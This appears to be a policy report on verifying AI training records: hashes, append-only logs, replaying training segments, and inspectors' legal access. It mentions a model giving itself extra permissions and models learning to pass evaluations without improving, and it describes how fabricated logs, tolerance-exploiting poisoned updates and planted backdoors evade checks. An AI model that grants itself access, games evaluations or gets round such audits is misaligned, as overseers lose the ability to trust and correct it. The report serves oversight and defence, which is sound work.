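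The same approach works for test results. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026), which measured how consistently language models behave as judges, links every number it reports to a file in an archive with a hash. It also lists which runs it excluded and why. A developer could do this for the tests in its release report, so that an inspector could trace a published score to the answers behind it.

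The decisions between stages are probably the hardest part to record, since people make many of them in conversation. According to Marin's unusually frank account of training its 8-billion-parameter model, the team had not planned the phases in advance and reacted to changing timelines and newly available data. It began one late phase, which ran from 11.1 to 12.75 trillion tokens, because it was short of time. An inspector needs to know what the team knew when it made each decision, even if the decision was unplanned.

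A good test of such records is whether they would let an inspector check a claim Anthropic makes about Mythos Preview. After staff began using the model internally, the company added reinforcement-learning environments that penalise it for things like giving itself extra permissions. Anthropic says it developed these environments without repeatedly checking them against its evaluations. Repeated checks could have taught the model to pass those tests without behaving better elsewhere. The inspector could use the records to list every evaluation the company ran between deciding to build the environments and first using them. If the team had evaluated 15 trial versions and kept the best-scoring one, the list would show it.

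A ledger of GPU-hours lets inspectors check a company's training records, much as the bottle count lets them check the records of a drug trial. If the company's chips were busy for 50 million GPU-hours and the logged jobs account for only 44 million, some jobs are missing or someone has made a mistake. Dean and Larsen think auditors could limit the error in such accounts to about 6% when a company tries to cheat. That is useful, but at a company with 100,000 GPUs, 6% is 6,000 GPUs, which is more than the Apertus team used to train its largest model.

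### Tracing a claim about reasoning text

A developer may state that no training reward depended on the model's private reasoning text. In December 2025, for example, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to its report on Claude Opus 4.5 clarifying that it had still not trained on the model's chain of thought. It later found an error that had exposed the reasoning of some later models to their graders.

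*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) writes the reward as r(q, o), where q is the task and o is the model's final output. This leaves out the model's reasoning, c. The developer claims that every grader had this form. One grader of the form r(q, c, o) makes the claim false, even if it scored very few attempts.

The inspector first has to settle what the claim covers. Anthropic's April report says the company does not train against monitoring of reasoning, with two exceptions. One was the error in the reward code. The other was some fine-tuning data from transcripts of earlier models, which the company had filtered with software that could read the reasoning. The filter gave no rewards, but it helped decide which reasoning the new model would learn to imitate. So a developer could truthfully say that its rewards did not depend on the reasoning and still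 have selected for reasoning that looks good.

The inspector then needs a list of the jobs that made the model. The inspector can use the hash of the released file to find the job that produced it. That job's manifest gives the starting checkpoint, the checkpoint's manifest gives an earlier one, and so on back to the initial parameters. A model merged from several others has several such chains. Suppose the search finds two reinforcement-learning jobs that used 400 environments in total. Their manifests record which version of each grader the jobs loaded.

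The inspector next reads the grader code and the code that prepares its input, because even a grader with good instructions will receive the reasoning if other code passes it the whole transcript. The inspector also reads the job settings, since one option might decide whether the transcript includes the reasoning. The inspector cannot check one environment and assume that the other 399 work the same way. Redwood Research speculates that at Anthropic many groups built environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for keeping the reasoning out of all of them. That would fit Anthropic's account, in which the error affected office tasks, tasks that involve operating a computer through its screen, and a few tasks in science and mathematics.

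So far the inspector has seen only what the graders were supposed to receive. For every attempt, the reward log should contain the task, the reasoning, the output, the score and the exact text that the grader received. A program can compare that text with the reasoning from the same attempt and flag any overlap. Some overlaps will be innocent, because models often repeat a line of their reasoning in the answer. Redwood Research thinks a person who knew what to look for would probably have caught Anthropic's error by reading 100 random grader inputs. But a sample of 100 would almost certainly have missed an earlier error at Anthropic, which affected fewer than one attempt in 10,000.

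Searching the whole log is better, and at least one company has done something like it. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI built a system for detecting this kind of grading, scanned previous training runs with it, and discovered a similar problem. OpenAI must have kept enough records of those runs for the scan to work.

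Access logs provide a separate check. If the developer stores reasoning apart from the rest of each transcript, it can log every program and person that opens the reasoning, and the graders' accounts should never appear in that log. Other accounts will legitimately appear, such as those of software that monitors for misbehaviour, and the inspector should find out what people did with the monitoring results. Anthropic says it does not train directly against its monitors but sometimes acts on what they find, which influences training indirectly. Apollo Research's worry about repeatedly adding nicer-looking reasoning therefore applies even when the claim about rewards is true.

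The most important record for an inspector is the exact text that each grader received. Without it, the inspector has no direct record linking the code to the score. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* ran into a minor version of this problem. An old archive held the parameters that a program had passed to a software library, but not the requests that the library then sent, so the study could argue that its new requests matched the old ones but could not verify it. An inspector might rebuild the graders' inputs from the saved attempts and the archived code, but would miss any fault that occurred only in the live system. If the developer had deleted the attempts as well, the inspector would have to trust that the archived code is the code that ran.

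Redwood Research suggests another way to test a grader. The inspector changes the reasoning in a saved attempt, leaves everything else alone, and has the grader score it again. If the score moves by more than the grader's normal variation, the grader can see the reasoning. The test requires a working copy of the grader, so when the grader is a model, the developer has to keep that model too.

Even a thorough search can miss some exposure. Anthropic said it had believed that it had removed almost all the sources, and then found more. In April it said that its error affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes. By August, in the figures that thezvi quotes, its estimate of the exposed episodes it trained on was 5.1% for that model and 2.7% for the later Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. An inspector who finds no exposure should therefore report which jobs and how many attempts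 the search covered, much as FDA inspectors report how many consent forms they read.

### What hashes and append-only logs can show

All of this assumes that the archived files are the ones the developer used, which a cryptographic hash helps to establish. The common method, SHA-256, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. Changing a comma in a grader's code produces a completely different string, and constructing a second file that produces the same string should be infeasible.

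The training job has to calculate a file's hash when it loads the file. A hash calculated a month later identifies the file in the archive but doesn't show what the job loaded. Software can also enforce a match with a list made in advance. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026), a study of ways to instruct a language model, listed the hash of every script before the work began, and its analysis stops if a script differs from the list. A training cluster could similarly block any job that uses a grader whose hash is not on the list of reviewed graders.

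An append-only log can make changes to past entries detectable. In a simple version, each entry eₙ gets a hash that also depends on the previous hash: hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, eₙ), where H is the hash function. Editing entry 500 changes h₅₀₀ and every later hash. But a developer that holds the whole log could edit the entry and quickly recalculate those hashes, so an outsider can detect the change only if they already have a copy of the original h₅₀₀ or a later hash. The developer could send its auditor the latest hash every evening with little effort.

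The plan for *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* has a hash and a precise time, 09:16:03 UTC on 26 October 2026, but the study acknowledges that only its own private repository records the time. A reader can check that a copy of the plan is genuine but must take the date on trust. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* avoided this problem by registering its plan with OSF, an outside research registry.

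A developer can send hashes to an auditor without revealing any secrets. The hashes of a log can be arranged as a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it and the top hash covers the whole log. To prove that an entry belongs to a log of a billion entries, the developer has to supply only about 30 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte. The auditor could keep the top hash from the day of the training run and, months later, ask to see the entry for one grader, which the developer could show without revealing any other entries.

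A digital signature also identifies whoever signed. Anthropic's roadmap says that the company now signs all text that goes into and out of its models internally, as part of an effort to check that outputs come from a specific set of model weights. The signing has already caught one extremely rare, harmless fault. Since reinforcement learning trains on a model's own outputs, such signatures could also help an inspector confirm which checkpoint produced a given attempt.

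None of these methods can show that an entry was true when somebody wrote it. If a manifest says that the virology filter was on, but the filter was misconfigured, the log will preserve the false statement. The methods also cannot show that the log is complete, since a job that never wrote to it leaves no gap in the sequence. Inspectors have to look for missing jobs in records that serve some other purpose, such as a data centre's power use, the cloud provider's bills or staff messages about the results. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for AI audits and consider the top two not yet feasible. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

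### Provenance standards

Software companies have worked on a similar problem for years because attackers sometimes tamper with a program after developers write it and before users install it. The Open Source Security Foundation maintains SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification for records of how software was built. Level 1 requires a record that names the build system and describes the process. Level 2 requires a hosted build service to create and sign the record. Level 3 requires the service to keep its signing key out of reach of the people whose software it builds.

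The third level would suit AI training well, because the cluster's own scheduling system would write and sign each run manifest, and researchers could not forge one. But even at this level, the specification requires only a best effort at listing all the inputs. A developer could follow it and still leave out a dataset, which is what an inspector checking the virology promise would be looking for.

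Another framework, in-toto, deals with the links between steps. The project's owner signs a layout that lists the steps and who may perform each one. Whoever carries out a step then signs a statement with the hashes of the files that went in and came out. For a training pipeline, a verifier could check that the files that left the filter are the ones that entered pretraining. The layout resembles a trial protocol, and it would be difficult to use because AI developers change their plans. The K2 Team went back to earlier checkpoints dozens of times during one run. A layout would have to allow for this, or the developer would have to sign a dated amendment each time.

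Model signing is much simpler. The Open Source Security Foundation released version 1.0 of its model-signing tool in 2025. The tool lists the hashes of all the files in a model, and the developer signs the list. Anyone who downloads the model can then check that it came from that developer and hasn't been changed since it was signed. The signature gives an inspector a reliable finished model to work backwards from, but no information about how the developer trained it.

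An AI bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what went into a model. The two main formats for software bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, added sections for AI models in 2023 and 2024 respectively. SPDX has fields for the datasets a developer used to train and test a model, and for how the data was collected and prepared. Most of these fields are optional, and the format has no natural place for the order of the training phases or for abandoned runs. Someone at the company also has to fill in the bill. An inspector may best use the bill as a written statement to check against the run manifests, starting with any dataset that a job loaded but the bill omits.

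## Can inspectors re-run training to check the records?

An inspector with the right records can repeat part of a training run and see whether the same numbers come out. This is called replay. A clinical trial inspector can't do the same with a patient's blood pressure reading from week 12, because that measurement can't be taken again. Replay can expose false entries in the records, which manifests and hashes preserve just as they preserve true ones. If a developer logged a job that it never ran, or ran it on different data, replaying the job should give different parameters from the ones on file.

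Reading the logs alone could easily miss a fabricated run. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) trained small neural networks and simulated a cheat who skipped the end of a run and filled the log with statistics copied from earlier steps, plus a little noise. Three programs that look for anomalies in such statistics ranked a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one at most 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Re-running a sample of the computation caught the cheat if the sample included a skipped stretch.

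### Replaying one segment

The inspector picks a segment of training between two saved checkpoints, k and k+1. They load checkpoint k and train on the recorded data, in the recorded order, with the recorded code and settings. The inspector stops at the point where the developer saved checkpoint k+1 and compares the resulting parameters with the saved ones.

Besides the parameters, checkpoint k must contain the training code's running averages of past adjustments, its schedule for the size of future ones, the state of its random number generator and its place in the data. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) warn in *ReplayAudit* that leaving any of these out can change the course of training even if the saved parameters look plausible.

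Let θₖ be the parameters in checkpoint k, θₖ₊₁ the parameters the developer recorded at the end of the segment, and θ̂ₖ₊₁ the parameters the inspector gets. Nguyen and colleagues measure the error as

e = ‖θ̂ₖ₊₁ − θₖ₊₁‖ / ‖θ̂ₖ₊₁ − θₖ‖

where the bars mean straight-line distance across all the parameters. The top of the fraction is the gap between the replay and the record. The bottom is how far the replay moved the model, which gives the gap a scale. A perfect match gives e = 0. If the developer skipped the segment and filed the same checkpoint twice, e = 1. The segment passes if e is below a tolerance, δ.

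To set the tolerance δ, the inspector replays segments they know to be honest and measures how large the error e gets. Nguyen and colleagues took the largest error on their own honest segments and multiplied it by ten, with a minimum of 0.0001. For example, if honest replays are off by at most 0.002, the tolerance is 0.02.

Re-running training to check the records works badly when honest replays are noisy. For one type of image-recognition network, the calibrated tolerance varied between 0.05 and 0.84. In one run, the cheat stopped training 35 steps into a 50-step segment. The resulting error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65, so the segment passed.

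A developer who knows the tolerance can also exploit it. Su, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *OVIG*, simulated a contractor who fine-tunes a 4-billion-parameter model and adds small changes, each as large as the check allows, to push it towards wrong answers on chosen questions. When the check measured the distance between parameters, the attack changed 13% of the target answers with 100-step segments and all of them with 2,000-step segments. Longer segments build up more error even when training is honest, so they need a looser tolerance.

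Su and colleagues did better by comparing gradients, the parameter adjustments computed from the training data. They check the full distribution of differences between the two sets of gradients, because a single distance can hide a large change to a few parameters. They calibrated the limits on these differences using ten kinds of GPU, then tripled them. None of the attacks succeeded, even with 2,000-step segments, and the check wrongly rejected at most 1.1% of honest segments in settings it was not calibrated for. They acknowledge that the limits may not hold after large changes to the model, software or hardware, so inspectors would probably have to recalibrate for each developer.

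### Why two honest runs differ

Honest replays vary slightly mainly because computers round numbers. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. Training consists largely of very long sums, and the order of the additions changes the last digits of each sum.

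A GPU splits a long sum into pieces and adds them in parallel. Changing the number of GPUs changes the pieces. Some operations also add numbers in whatever order the parallel threads finish, so the same machine can give different results for the same calculation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from a leading Chinese developer, gives this as a common cause of differences between training runs.

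Other differences come from the chips. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) explains that hardware can round either once or twice when it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. Chips from different makers also generate different random numbers from the same seed. Software versions matter too. PyTorch, a popular framework for training models, guarantees repeatable results only within one release on one platform, according to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026). An inspector would therefore need the archived software as well as the data.

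Each training step starts from the result of the one before, so small differences can grow. This is one reason to replay short segments from saved checkpoints instead of repeating the whole run. Newer number formats make the problem worse. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) found that when the same model ran on four GPUs instead of two, 18 times as many of its next-word predictions changed in a 4-bit format as in the usual 16-bit one. Developers have a strong incentive to adopt 4-bit formats because they make training cheaper.

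### Removing the differences, and what it costs

A developer can remove the differences by fixing the order of additions or by using enough precision that the order doesn't matter. Donaghy and colleagues call a computation deterministic if it gives the same result every time on the same machine, and reproducible if it also gives the same result, bit for bit, on different hardware. Reproducibility is much harder to achieve.

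| Source | What matches exactly | Model | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Fine-tuning, on the same type of GPU with the same software | 2,100 replayed steps, on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters | 13–50% at 7 billion parameters, rising with the length of the text |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Training on AMD and NVIDIA chips, and with the work divided differently between GPUs | 200 steps, 8 billion parameters | 12–60% on larger inputs and up to 77% on smaller ones, compared with ordinary 4-bit training |
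| Donaghy and colleagues | Pretraining, on NVIDIA GPUs, Apple GPUs and ordinary processors | A full pretraining run, 1.6 billion parameters | About 5 times slower |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Training and inference with the developer's own software | A leading open model | "Minimal", with no figure for training |

Exact replay takes much less computing time if it only has to work on the same kind of machine than if it has to work on any machine. Rhyner and colleagues list a slowdown of only 2% for the deterministic mode of Megatron Core, NVIDIA's training library, but the mode's results change if the developer divides the work differently between GPUs. Inspectors would need the least computing time if they used the developer's type of GPU, software and way of dividing the work.

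Developers may already be making training deterministic for their own reasons. DeepSeek says that determinism helps its researchers find the causes of sudden jumps in the loss. *DASH* (2026) reports that companies increasingly treat deterministic training as standard practice, although one popular piece of software loses up to 37.9% of its speed in deterministic mode. *OpGuard* (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, University of Michigan and ByteDance) compares runs bit by bit to find bugs in large-scale training. So a developer might well have the tools for replay before any inspector asks for them.

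### From proof-of-learning to sealed records

In 2021 Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, in which the trainer logs checkpoints and the data used between them, and a verifier re-runs some of the segments, starting with those where the parameters changed most. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to check the data without re-running training. A model tends to fit recently seen examples unusually well, so each checkpoint should show this pattern on the data the developer says it used most recently. Srivastava and colleagues (2024) handled differences between the trainer's and verifier's hardware by having the trainer record rounding decisions for the verifier to copy.

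The early schemes proved unsound. According to Nguyen and colleagues, later work showed that a cheat could forge proof-of-learning logs that passed the check and took less computation than honest training. When Su and colleagues tested a version of the check on recent data against their attack, the contractor changed 86% of the target answers, the same as with no check. That check was meant to show which data the trainer used, so it would not be expected to catch changes to the updates themselves. Recording the rounding decisions is more rigorous, but Su and colleagues estimate that it would take over 1,100 times as much storage as their own method.

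Newer protocols give the trainer less freedom. In the system built by Xia and colleagues, the trainer commits to hashes of every step and to complete checkpoints before the auditor draws the steps to check. To test it, they fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps and planted three faults: a false loss, a false update size, and a skipped update. The auditor drew ten steps at random, and the first seven passed. At the eighth, step 35, the logged update size was zero but the replay produced about 0.085, so the auditor rejected the run. Training took about six minutes and the audit took under two and a half.

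Fine-tuning of this kind takes much less computation than pretraining. Xia and colleagues used a method that leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters. Donaghy and colleagues, at the company Gensyn, went further by making a whole pretraining run replayable, using a library of reproducible operations that *Verde* (2025) describes. They published the data, a checkpoint every 100 steps and a hash for every step. Anyone can replay a step on a single machine, which does the work of each of the cluster's GPUs in turn. No single person could check the whole run this way, so Donaghy and colleagues propose that many volunteers each check a few steps.

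The run took 48 GPUs about a month. Partly because of the slowdown, Donaghy and colleagues trained on roughly a tenth as much text as the Allen Institute used for a comparable model, and their model scored worse on standard tests. All of these demonstrations were far smaller than the K2 Team's 375-billion-parameter model, so exact replay of a frontier run would still require engineering work. The DeepSeek report suggests that a leading developer could do much of that work if it wanted to.

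As Nguyen and colleagues point out about their own protocol, replaying individual segments also would not stop a developer from showing inspectors segments from one honest run and releasing a different model. To prevent this, the inspector should check that each segment ends with exactly the parameters that the next one starts from, and that the last segment ends with the released model. This check requires only the hashes. The first segment should start from random parameters that the inspector can regenerate from the recorded seed, because otherwise the developer could hide earlier training in the starting parameters.

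### What it costs to replay a sample

Suppose a developer uses 10,000 GPUs for 90 days, or 21.6 million GPU-hours, and saves checkpoints that divide the run into 2,000 equal segments. Each segment takes 10,800 GPU-hours. The inspector chooses 20 at random and replays them at the original speed:

20 × 10,800 = 216,000 GPU-hours, or 1% of the original compute.

With 1,000 GPUs, the inspector would finish in nine days. At an assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, the replay would cost about $430,000. Loading checkpoints would probably add little. In Xia and colleagues' tests, restoring a checkpoint already in memory took about a tenth of a second, while replaying one step took around 3.5 seconds. The estimate leaves out any stretches of training that the developer abandoned, which would add more segments.

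Making the run replayable could take far more compute than replaying it. If deterministic software slowed the whole run by 13%, the low end of what Xia and colleagues measured at 7 billion parameters, the developer would use an extra 2.8 million GPU-hours, more than ten times what the inspector would use. At 2%, the developer would use about twice as much as the inspector. Accepting small differences between the replay and the original run avoids this overhead, but risks letting through the kind of tampering that Su and colleagues simulated. With their method, replaying 1% of a long fine-tuning run, with five verifiers repeating the work, added about 3% to the total compute.

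Storage is the other large expense. A model with a trillion parameters might need 12 terabytes per checkpoint, assuming 4 bytes for each parameter and 4 for each of its two running averages. Keeping all 2,001 checkpoints would take about 24 petabytes. The developer could keep a tenth as many, but each segment would be ten times longer, and replaying 20 of them would take 10% of the original compute.

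### What replay cannot reveal

A matching replay shows only that the recorded inputs produce the recorded output in the segments the inspector chose. If a developer tampered with one segment out of 2,000, an inspector who sampled 20 would have a 99% chance of missing it. Donaghy and colleagues note that a few data points can be enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers, so tampering with one segment could be enough.

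Replay also repeats honest mistakes. If a misconfigured filter left the virology papers in the training data, the replay would train on them too and match the records perfectly. Someone still has to read the data, or run a corrected filter over it and see what the filter removes.

Undeclared runs are a harder problem, because an inspector cannot replay a job that isn't on the list. Checking that the segments join up would reveal extra training on the released model, but not a secret model that wrote some of the training data or 19 other versions that failed a safety test. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, suggest using replay to check a ledger of GPU-hours, which could expose missing jobs. A verifier would re-run some of the declared jobs to confirm that they used the GPU-hours claimed. They wrote with treaties between rival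 states in mind, and judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research.

Reinforcement learning is difficult to check because the model generates its own training data. An inspector can load the saved attempts and scores and replay the parameter update in the usual way, but this does not show that the checkpoint produced those attempts. To test that, the inspector has to generate them again with arithmetic that matches the original run exactly, because a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it.

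Re-running training to check the records is becoming practical for tasks that need nothing outside the developer's own systems. Running a model on NVIDIA GPUs is usually deterministic with modern software, according to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), but the number of requests a GPU handles together can affect the result. A developer could log that number or use software whose answers don't depend on it. An early version of such software, from the company Thinking Machines Lab, took 1.6 to 2.1 times as long as ordinary software, according to Rhyner and colleagues. *Detent* (2026) describes a system that comes close to normal speed. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch*, by the makers of vLLM (a widely used program for running language models), demonstrates reinforcement learning on a 1.7-billion-parameter model in which the training and text-generating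 software agree bit for bit.

Exact arithmetic does not make training repeatable if the model searched the live web, because the search results will have changed. If another company's model simulated the user or graded the attempts, that company may have updated or withdrawn it. The developer can save every response as it arrives, and the inspector can feed the saved responses back in. The replay then shows what the model did given those responses, but not whether they are genuine. The inspector has to check that by comparing them with records other people made at the time, such as the search company's logs, as in a drug trial.

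## What access would inspectors need, and what can they get today?

Inspectors need access to read logs, compare hashes or replay training. US law gives FDA inspectors the right to enter a hospital that tests a drug and makes it a crime to refuse them. AI developers, by contrast, have mostly granted access by agreement, on terms they helped write. Several laws and pledges from 2026 have begun to change this, but none gives inspectors powers as broad as the FDA's.

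### The FDA's powers over clinical trials

Section 704 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act lets an FDA inspector who shows credentials and gives written notice enter and inspect a site at reasonable times and in a reasonable manner. Congress wrote it mainly with factories and warehouses in mind. In 2022 Congress added an explicit power to enter sites involved in clinical research and to inspect all records of how a study was conducted, what it found and how the sponsor analysed it.

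FDA regulations require a doctor running a clinical trial to let FDA staff see, copy and verify the trial's records on request (21 CFR 312.68). A matching rule covers the trial's sponsor (21 CFR 312.58). The right to copy matters because the inspector leaves with evidence that the site cannot alter afterwards. The doctor can withhold patients' names unless the inspector needs to study particular cases more closely or has reason to believe that the records describe invented patients or results.

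Section 704 bars inspectors from seeing financial data, prices and most personnel files, but lets them check the qualifications of technical staff. A similar rule would work for AI training, because an inspector needs to know who reviewed a grader and whether that person understood the code, but not what the company pays them.

Failing to keep a trial's records for the required two years is itself a violation, because a right to see records is of little use if nobody has to keep them.

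Refusing an inspector is a crime under section 301 of the same Act, punishable by up to a year in prison. The commercial consequences probably matter more. The FDA can disregard data it could not verify, and it can disqualify an investigator who repeatedly or deliberately breaks the rules. A sponsor that wants approval therefore wants its sites to cooperate, even abroad, where US inspectors cannot force their way in. No US statute yet makes an AI company's right to sell a model depend on the state of its training records, so the company would lose much less by refusing an inspector.

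### What an inspector of training would need

To check the promise about virology papers or the claim that graders never saw a model's reasoning, an inspector would need several kinds of access.

**Code repositories.** The inspector needs the full history of the code, because the current version of a filter may not be the one that ran. Read-only access is enough, and it protects the inspector from accusations of changing the code.

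**Job logs.** The inspector needs the complete list of jobs from the cluster's own scheduling system. A list prepared by staff would leave out any jobs they forgot or considered irrelevant, and those are the jobs the inspector is looking for.

**Datasets.** At 300 tokens a minute, one person would need about 95,000 years to read a training corpus of 15 trillion tokens, so the inspector has to run a search program over the data where it is stored. This takes computing time and help from someone who knows the storage system. A search might find no virology papers because it is broken, so the inspector should first check that it can find a document known to be in the corpus.

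**Messages.** Staff make many decisions between training stages in conversation, so the inspector needs some of their messages. The developer could share only those sent in the training team's channels during the run. Its lawyers will want to withhold legal advice, but a list of the withheld messages, with dates and senders, would at least show the inspector where the gaps are.

Inspectors would need to interview staff in private, because an engineer may not mention a failed filter with their manager in the room. Interviews also help inspectors find records, since someone may mention a spreadsheet that isn't on any list. Staff would need protection from retaliation, or few would say anything useful.

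Inspectors should be able to sample any job, dataset or grader they choose and receive its records quickly, because a developer with three weeks to respond could use that time to alter or remove records.

**A secure place to work.** FDA inspectors can take photocopies away, but nobody should take a copy of a frontier model out of an AI company. The inspector could work in a locked room at the developer's offices, on machines that can read the archive and replay training but cannot send anything out. The inspector could write down a file's hash and require the developer to keep the original, instead of copying the file.

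Inspectors need to be able to publish their conclusions without the developer's consent. The developer can reasonably ask them to remove trade secrets from the report, but it should not be able to remove unfavourable findings.

### What laws and pledges provide

No current law or pledge on AI clearly lets an outsider pick a training job from a complete list and demand its records.

| Law or pledge | Enter premises? | See training records? | Pick samples? |
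|---|---|---|---|
| FDA law on trials, for comparison | Yes | Yes, all records of the trial | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 91 and 92 | No | Documents and information on request, and access to the model, including source code | Only by describing what to send |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | No general right, but the developer can require auditors to work on its premises | Whatever is "reasonably necessary" for the audit | Not specified |
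| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | Depends on the auditor's contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |
| California Assure Act, a bill | Yes, auditors would work inside companies | Depends on the final text | Depends on the final text |
| Pledge to the White House | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Under Article 91, it can request the documentation that the Act requires developers to write, along with any additional information it needs to judge whether they comply. Each request must explain its purpose, specify the information and set a deadline. The Commission made its first requests on 24 August.

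The required documentation covers the design of the training process, the origin and selection of the data, and the amount of computing power used. These summaries are written for a regulator, so they resemble a sponsor's report on a clinical trial more than a patient's file. But the phrase about additional information is broad and could plausibly cover a filter's log or a list of training jobs. The weakness is that the Commission has to know what to ask for, and the developer searches its own records.

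Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough to judge compliance or when it is investigating systemic risks. The Office can request access to the model through an interface or other technical means, "including source code". If the Commission interprets the article broadly, an evaluator could read a grader's code, but the text does not mention training data, job logs or staff messages.

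Neither article lets officials enter a developer's offices, but another EU law, the Digital Services Act, allows the Commission to inspect the premises of very large online platforms and ask for explanations of their algorithms. The AI Act itself is stricter about high-risk products, such as software that screens job applicants. National authorities can obtain full access to the training data for those products when their work requires it.

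The AI Office can back its requests with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. Staffing may limit the office more than its legal powers do. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. A team of that size could read documents from a handful of developers, but it could not easily trace several training runs a year.

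**Illinois.** From 1 January 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Illinois was the first state to require such audits, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The bill passed the state's House 110–0 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026), and the governor signed it in July.

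The auditor checks whether the developer complies with its own published safety framework and with the Act's other duties, including a ban on materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a framework promised to leave virology papers out of the training data to keep the model from helping to make a biological weapon, the auditor would have a strong argument for seeing the filter's log, since the Act grants access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit. A framework that promised only to manage training data responsibly would give the auditor much less to check. The Act may therefore encourage companies to write vague frameworks.

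The Act does not specify who decides what is reasonably necessary, and it does not mention interviews. It also lets the developer impose security rules on the auditor, including limits on taking notes and copying or removing materials. These limits are understandable when the materials describe how to build a frontier model, but they could prevent a careful inspection. For example, an auditor who cannot write down a file's hash cannot later show that somebody replaced the file.

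The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days, and must describe and justify its redactions where it can do so safely. It must keep the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterward. The Act sets no retention period for the training records behind the report, though the same period would suit them well.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $1.5 billion.

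**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing in September 2026, both mainly about the auditors. SB 813 concerns independent verification organisations, which would assess whether AI systems comply with state law. It gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to take certain steps towards selecting and regulating these organisations, according to the digest on CalMatters. An earlier version would have created a commission to write two sets of standards, one for legal compliance and a more demanding one for best practice, according to a California State Assembly analysis.

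AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and, according to CIO Dive, sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. Auditors may not take a job with a company while auditing it, or audit a company in which they have an interest that would impair their judgement. According to the CalMatters digest of the law, they also may not stop their own employees from reporting wrongdoing, and the state can investigate violations and remove an auditor from the register. These rules could make an auditor's conclusions more trustworthy, but the auditor would presumably still need a contract with the developer to get access.

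The Assure Act, which California lawmakers introduced in December 2026, would place outside auditors inside major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models (Washenko, 2026, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*). State officials could also halt the training of a model in an emergency (AIAIAI.FYI, 2026, *California lawmakers introduce Assure Act to place auditors inside AI firms*). The power to stop training would give developers a reason to cooperate that the Illinois law does not. To use that power wisely, officials would need records good enough to show what a run contains while it is still going.

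Three bills before Congress would set up a federal regulator that tests advanced AI and can block dangerous models. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judge the draft SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, whereas the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would rely on independent organisations. None of the bills is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

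For now, the main federal commitment is the pledge that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic made to the White House. Each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December and set minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by 31 January 2027. Each will also aim to have an independent board committee review its compliance by then, Stan reports. The pledge sets no terms for the auditor's access, so a company could meet it by letting the auditor search its job logs or by only handing over a folder of policies.

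### Assurance levels

Since these arrangements differ so much, people reading an audit's conclusions need to know how thorough it was. Brundage and colleagues designed four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at this level and recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers. At AAL-2, which they recommend as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's statements and examine the organisation as a whole. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less for granted, until they can rule out significant deception.

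To check a claim that graders never saw a model's reasoning, an AAL-1 auditor might read the company's account of its training and test the finished model. An AAL-2 auditor might also read the graders' code, search a sample of their inputs and interview the engineers. An AAL-4 auditor would have to establish that no job is missing from the logs, which requires records of computing power that the company could not have falsified. This last step is the hardest. An auditor should state the level along with the conclusion, because "no exposure found" would mean something quite different at each level.

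Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have more access at higher levels of assurance. This access would cover model internals, training processes, the allocation of computing power, governance records and interviews. Auditors would choose their own measures and could widen the scope if they found something unexpected. The company could correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. If information is too sensitive to leave the site, a few auditors could read it there under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could summarise it for the rest of the team.

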